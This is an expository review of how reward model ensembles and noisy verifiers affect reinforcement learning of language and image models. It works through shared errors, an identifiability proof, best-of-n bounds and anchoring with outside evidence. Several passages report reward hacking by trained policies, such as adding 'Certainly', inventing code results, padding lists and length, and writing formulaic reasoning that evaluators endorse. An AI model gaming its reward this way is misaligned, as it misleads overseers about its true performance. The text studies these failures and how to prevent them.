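The other study is about image inpainting, in which a model fills a missing region of a picture. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated 16 versions of each image and ranked them with nine reward models. They used the versions with the best and worst average ranks as a preference pair for DPO. Averaging ranks avoids the scale problem that affected the raw average in the LASeR experiments. The table gives GPT-4's scores out of 100 for two inpainting models trained this way.

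| Ensemble | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Nine reward models, equal weights | 83.05 | 87.61 |
| Weights proportional to earlier GPT-4 scores | 83.48 | 89.19 |
| Equal weights without the weakest reward model | 83.66 | 88.97 |

The weights in the second row came from an earlier experiment, in which Yuan and colleagues trained an inpainting model on each reward model alone and had GPT-4 score the results. The weights stayed fixed during training, so they are unequal but don't use a training signal. GPT-4 also judged the final images, which favours an ensemble weighted by GPT-4's preferences.

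The weights probably did not cause the improvement. On the main benchmark, the earlier scores for FLUX.1 Fill ranged only from 83.9 to 84.7, so weights proportional to them would differ by about 1%. Such weights could change which images were chosen only where average ranks were almost tied. For BrushNet, the gain of 0.43 points was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.89 in GPT-4's repeated scoring. Dropping one weak reward model, a much simpler change, did about as well for both inpainting models.

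Yuan and colleagues warn that their weighting may make reward hacking worse. Two of their reward models reward opposite styles. HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed images with vivid colours, while PickScore gives higher scores to dimmer, plainer ones. With equal weights, the trained models' images fell between the two styles. Giving either reward model much more influence would shift the images back towards the style it scores highly.

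## Errors that every reward model shares

Averaging could balance HPSv2 against PickScore because the two favour opposite styles. But if every reward model in an ensemble makes the same error, no set of weights that add up to 1 can remove it, however many models there are. The policy then trains on a misspecified reward, which usually does far more damage than random errors.

### How much random error training tolerates

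The clearest comparisons come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier replaces the reward model. The verifier checks an answer against the known solution, or runs code against tests, and usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. Because researchers know the true reward, they can corrupt it in a chosen way and measure how much this harms training.

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability $a$ and rejects correct ones with probability $b$, whatever else the response contains. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the expected reward is

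$$a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that GRPO subtracts the average reward of all the responses to a prompt, which removes the constant $a$ and leaves the true signal multiplied by $J = 1-a-b$. A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has $J = 0.6$, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) interprets $J$ as the verifier's distance from random guessing. At $J = 0$ the rewards carry no information, and below zero they favour wrong answers.

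In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. With probability $p$, they reversed every test result for the whole group of responses to a prompt. This reverses the direction of that group's update, so the expected update is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, or 40% of it at $p = 0.3$. The trained policy still scored within 1 point of the clean result of 0.890 at every noise level up to 20%, and 2.0 points below it at 30%. At 40% the loss was much larger. The test had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

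The pattern of the flips also mattered. Reversing the results of 10% of individual responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a prompt came up, so their verifier made no consistent errors that the policy could learn. When a language model judged the programs instead, the best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

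Tolerance of noisy rewards also varies between model families. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 maths test when rewards were reversed on 40% of training questions, and 75.9% when they were clean. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models deteriorated once 50% were replaced, as did Qwen models on graph problems, which are rarer in pretraining data. In maths, Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones. After further pretraining on maths and then training on written-out reasoning, a small Llama model could learn even with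 70% of the answers replaced.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier work overstated this robustness. They rechecked a dataset whose labels were supposedly all wrong and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed those, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining data scored 8 to 10 points lower than the same model trained on clean data. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, starting from 1.5 points at 10%. At 50%, five modified training algorithms did about as well as ordinary GRPO, so none of them made up for the bad labels. These wrong labels were again the model's own mistakes, which are harder to average out than random errors.

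Results from Qwen models need particular care. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 even when trained on random rewards. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, which suggests it had seen many of the problems before.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

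*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic errors on one task, adding and subtracting decimals. The researchers trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B. Both start at about 20% accuracy and reach about 90% with a correct verifier. The final accuracies in the table come from Gupta and Joshi's summary, which gives 85.6% for clean training.

| Verifier's error | What the policy did | Result |
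|---|---|---|
| Reverses some rewards at random | Found nothing to exploit | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Qwen switched to Chinese | Slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Settled for approximate answers | Accuracy stopped rising early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Added the word to mostly sound working | Accuracy stopped rising at 64.3% |
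| Accepts anything containing "python" | Wrote code and made up its result | Accuracy fell to 0.6% |

The two words come with different behaviour. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging how much better responses containing a given phrase were, at the start of training, than other responses to the same question. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse when the phrase tended to appear in worse responses, but only stopped progress early when it tended to appear in better ones. Progress stopped in the second case because the policy soon earned full reward whether or not it solved the problem.

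The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much its errors harmed training. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the truth. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the truth halved the range of accepted errors but made training worse, probably because the rewards then pushed the policy consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

A policy also has to discover an error before exploiting it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built biases into a language-model judge and trained Qwen3-4B against it on two datasets. On both datasets, the policy learned to exploit the judge's preferences for certain words and for self-praise. It did not exploit the judge's preference for a certain tone on one dataset, or its preference for a certain format on the other.

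Learned reward models have similar weaknesses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that they respond to an answer's position and to the writing style of particular language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy tests can miss such errors because optimisation leads to unfamiliar responses.

### Shared error and disagreement

The theory of Afrin and Shihab separates the errors that averaging reduces from those it leaves in place. Write the score that member $i$ gives to response $y$ as

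$$R_i(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_i(x) + e_i(x,y), \qquad e_i = c + u_i$$

Here $q$ is the true quality and $b_i$ is the member's general harshness or leniency on that prompt. The remaining error $e_i$ has a part $c$ that all members share and a part $u_i$ of the member's own. If these parts are independent and the members are equally lenient, then

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

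where $D$ is the disagreement, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The first equation is the earlier variance formula in another form. The second doesn't contain $c$ at all.

Two ensembles of four reward models show how misleading disagreement can be as a measure of error. In the first, the shared error has a variance of 0.8 and each member's own error has a variance of 0.2. The disagreement is 0.15, and the variance of the average error is 0.85. In the second, the shared variance is 0.1 and the individual variance is 0.9, so the disagreement is 0.675 and the variance of the average error is 0.325. The first ensemble's members disagree less than a quarter as much as the second's, but their average has 2.6 times the error variance.

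Disagreement can also be high but harmless. If one reward model scores every poem two points lower than the others, the models disagree about every poem, but the average still ranks the poems in the same order because each poem's average score falls by the same amount.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared error

It might seem that enough scores, or a clever enough statistic, would eventually expose the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove otherwise. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

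$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_i' = e_i - h$$

Every score stays the same, since

$$q' + b_i + e_i' = (q+h) + b_i + (e_i-h) = R_i$$

The differences between members also stay the same, but the average error changes by $-h$. Any calculation that uses only the scores therefore gives the same answer in both cases, even though the shared error differs. The zero average serves only to keep constant offsets in $b_i$.

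For example, let $h$ be positive for long answers and negative for short ones. The scores would be identical whether people really prefer long answers, or whether they don't care about length and all the reward models overrate it. More responses, or more reward models with the same bias, would not distinguish the two cases.

A method can avoid the proof's conclusion by making an assumption about the errors. Afrin and Shihab mention CARE, which assumes a particular structure for quality and for the hidden influences that judges share. Its estimates are only as good as that assumption. In their test on school mathematics, CARE chose correct answers no more often than a plain average did.

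### What a larger search does to the error

A best-of-n search looks for the highest score, so it tends to find responses with favourable errors. Let $z_1,\dots,z_K$ be the average errors on $K$ candidate responses, and suppose their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all the exponentials, so for any positive $\lambda$

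$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j z_j\Big] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_j}\big] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Apart from the members' average leniency on the prompt, the ensemble overstates the quality of the response it selects by at most this amount in expectation. The expected loss in quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice this bound.

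If four reward models have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, then $v = 0.625$, and the bound is 2.08 with 32 candidates and 2.94 with 1,024. Adding infinitely many similar models would lower the second figure only to 2.63, all of it due to error that the models share.

Gao and colleagues measure optimisation by a distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling with many candidates, $\log K$ is about 1 more than that divergence, so the largest overstatement the bound allows grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

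This is an upper bound, so real errors may grow more slowly. It holds only if errors on the searched responses behave as they did during calibration. Reinforcement learning can break this condition, because the policy changes in response to earlier scores and may move towards responses with larger errors. The bound therefore suits best-of-n sampling better than PPO.

Afrin and Shihab checked the theory on real reward models from three families, using a separate Llama-based reward model to stand in for true quality. Two small language models each wrote up to 32 responses per prompt for 200 test prompts. The table compares one reward model with the average of four, using standardised scores.

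| Response generator | Overstatement, one model | Overstatement, four models | Quality loss, one model | Quality loss, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

Averaging cut the overstatement in scores by a third or more but the quality loss by only 10 to 16%, so it made the scores more believable without making the choices much better. The comparison used only one panel of four models, so which models were added may matter as much as how many.

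The mathematics test avoided that problem by trying every combination of five reward models and checking answers exactly. Averaging all five reduced the overstatement by 0.107 compared with single models (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). None of the other rules, including the minimum and a disagreement penalty, chose correct answers reliably more often than averaging did.

### Exploits that survived averaging

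In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues had already found shared errors in reward models trained on human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task, giving 25 for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but their scores diverged on the policy's responses, especially between models from different pretraining runs. Given 16 responses, two models from different runs gave their top score to different responses more than half the time.

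Averaging was more useful when the reward models had different pretraining seeds. In best-of-n sampling for summarisation, summaries chosen by the largest single reward models won 85.3% of comparisons with the starting policy on average. An ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. Taking the mean usually worked at least as well as more cautious ways of combining the rewards. Reinforcement learning still led to overoptimisation in some runs, most often with single models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds.

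Some exploits worked on every member:

- Policies trained to be helpful wrote far more lists. The share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% with the ensemble.
- Policies trained on summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied more of the source text.
- Policies trained to write factually consistent summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

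Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble generalize in the same way to responses far from the training data. Models trained with different seeds can disagree about which familiar responses are good, while all of them still treat an extreme amount of a rewarded feature as good.

Unrelated models can also fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a Qwen3-4B policy with the log-probability that a language model would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. They averaged this over four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell with longer training while the averaged reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. When the policy was the only evaluator,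 similar failures included assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother than a single evaluator's, as expected, but didn't prevent the collapse. The experiment is unusual because one evaluator was the policy itself, which changed during training, and because using raw log-probabilities could have given some evaluators more influence than others. It is still a direct example of an average reward rising as true performance falls.

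### Disagreement as a warning

A developer might hope that the members would start to disagree before such a collapse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value should keep the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on the average score of three Qwen3-1.7B reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured damage by adding up how far the averaged reward exceeded accuracy, each relative to its starting value.

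| Setting of $\beta$ | Disagreement | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Disagreement and damage rose together, so disagreement was of some use as a warning. But between the last two settings, disagreement rose by only 3% while the damage more than tripled. It would have been hard to choose in advance a threshold that separated those two runs.

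The study is also weak support for a general rule. It tests one model family in three settings, and it describes the correlation between disagreement and damage within each run only as "moderate", "higher" or "highest". Its account of the results is inconsistent too. It defines the gap as reward minus accuracy, but interprets mostly negative gaps as evidence that the reward overestimates performance. In its explanation, a higher $\beta$ makes the policy's outputs less varied, but the proof in its appendix implies the opposite.

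A sudden rise in disagreement is still a good reason to inspect what the policy is writing, but low disagreement gives little reassurance.

### Whether training signals escape the limit

LASeR and similar methods choose reward models using the policy's loss, which depends on labels produced from those models' scores. In the earlier example, the loss therefore cannot show whether length matters. The reward models give the same labels in the world where it matters and the world where it doesn't, so a policy with the same starting parameters and random choices takes the same training steps and has the same loss in both. A bandit guided by that loss then picks the same reward models.

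This is an inference from the identification proof, which Afrin and Shihab do not apply to training signals. The loss could still be useful, because the policy learned from a great deal of human text before training with these reward models, and that knowledge might help to tell good labels from bad ones. For the loss to do this, some assumption has to connect it to quality. One such assumption is that the policy's mistakes differ from the reward models'. A second is that good labels are easier to learn than biased ones. A third is that most labels are right and a faulty reward model stands out by contradicting them. As explained earlier in the discussion of policy loss, a simple length bias can violate the second assumption, and a bias that most members share violates the third.

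Choosing among reward models or reweighting them reduces an error only when at least one model lacks the error or has less of it. If all the models share the error equally, even a perfect training signal cannot remove it by changing their weights. The developer then has to correct the scores directly, retrain the models on better data or add a different source of reward.

Signals from reward-model training can better expose errors that the reward models share but the annotators don't, because they compare each model with human labels, which come from outside the ensemble.

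Policies rewarded only for their own behaviour, without any outside check, can collapse. Rahman and colleagues rewarded policies for their confidence or for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement helped only the models specialised in maths; a Qwen2.5-3B policy trained on science improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. In another majority-vote run, described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. These results are a warning about self-confirming signals, but they do not test LASeR, which has more information than these methods because it starts with trained reward models.

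### Evidence from outside the ensemble

A known answer, a reliable verifier or a careful human judgement can distinguish the two worlds because each depends on true quality. Afrin and Shihab call such a measurement an anchor. Labelled preferences, like those that helped BayesianRouter, can also do this when the labels are accurate.

Small amounts of outside evidence can greatly reduce the harm from shared errors. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the true answer on 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable through long training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier on some training steps and a faulty one on the rest. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten was enough for a policy that had stopped improving early to recover most of the lost performance, but preventing a collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases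 the policy still learned to trigger the faulty verifier, but it also solved the problem.

The choice of which problems to label also matters. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

Models can also use a few true rewards to predict the missing ones. In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had true rewards for 20% of responses and trained a network to predict the rest from similar questions and answers. Two Qwen2.5 policies trained this way reached 96.6% and 97.3% of the performance of policies trained with all the true rewards. Training on only the 20% with true rewards reached 89% and 96%, so much of the result came from those rewards. The predicted rewards added 5.4 points for the smaller policy and 1.4 for the larger.

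An anchor is useful only if its errors differ from the ensemble's. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. They found more overoptimisation when they used PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those preferences. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab used as anchors had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of anchor could completely change the apparent error on those prompts.

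Two imperfect anchors can correct for each other's random noise. If their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, the covariance between the ensemble's errors measured against one anchor and those measured against the other equals the ensemble's true error covariance. An exact checker and a human reviewer are more likely to meet this condition than two related language models. Certifying a limit on the error takes far more data than detecting a problem. Afrin and Shihab's certificate was uninformative with 80 response pairs, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000.

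A human audit of one suspected bias can be much smaller. Suppose the ensemble scores the longer response higher in 80% of pairs, but people who check the content prefer it in only 55%. With 100 independent comparisons, the 55% figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 25-point gap would be clear. The pairs should come from the current policy, since an audit of its earlier responses could miss an exploit it has since learned. If the gap is real, the developer can subtract a length correction from the average score or retrain the reward models with the new comparisons.
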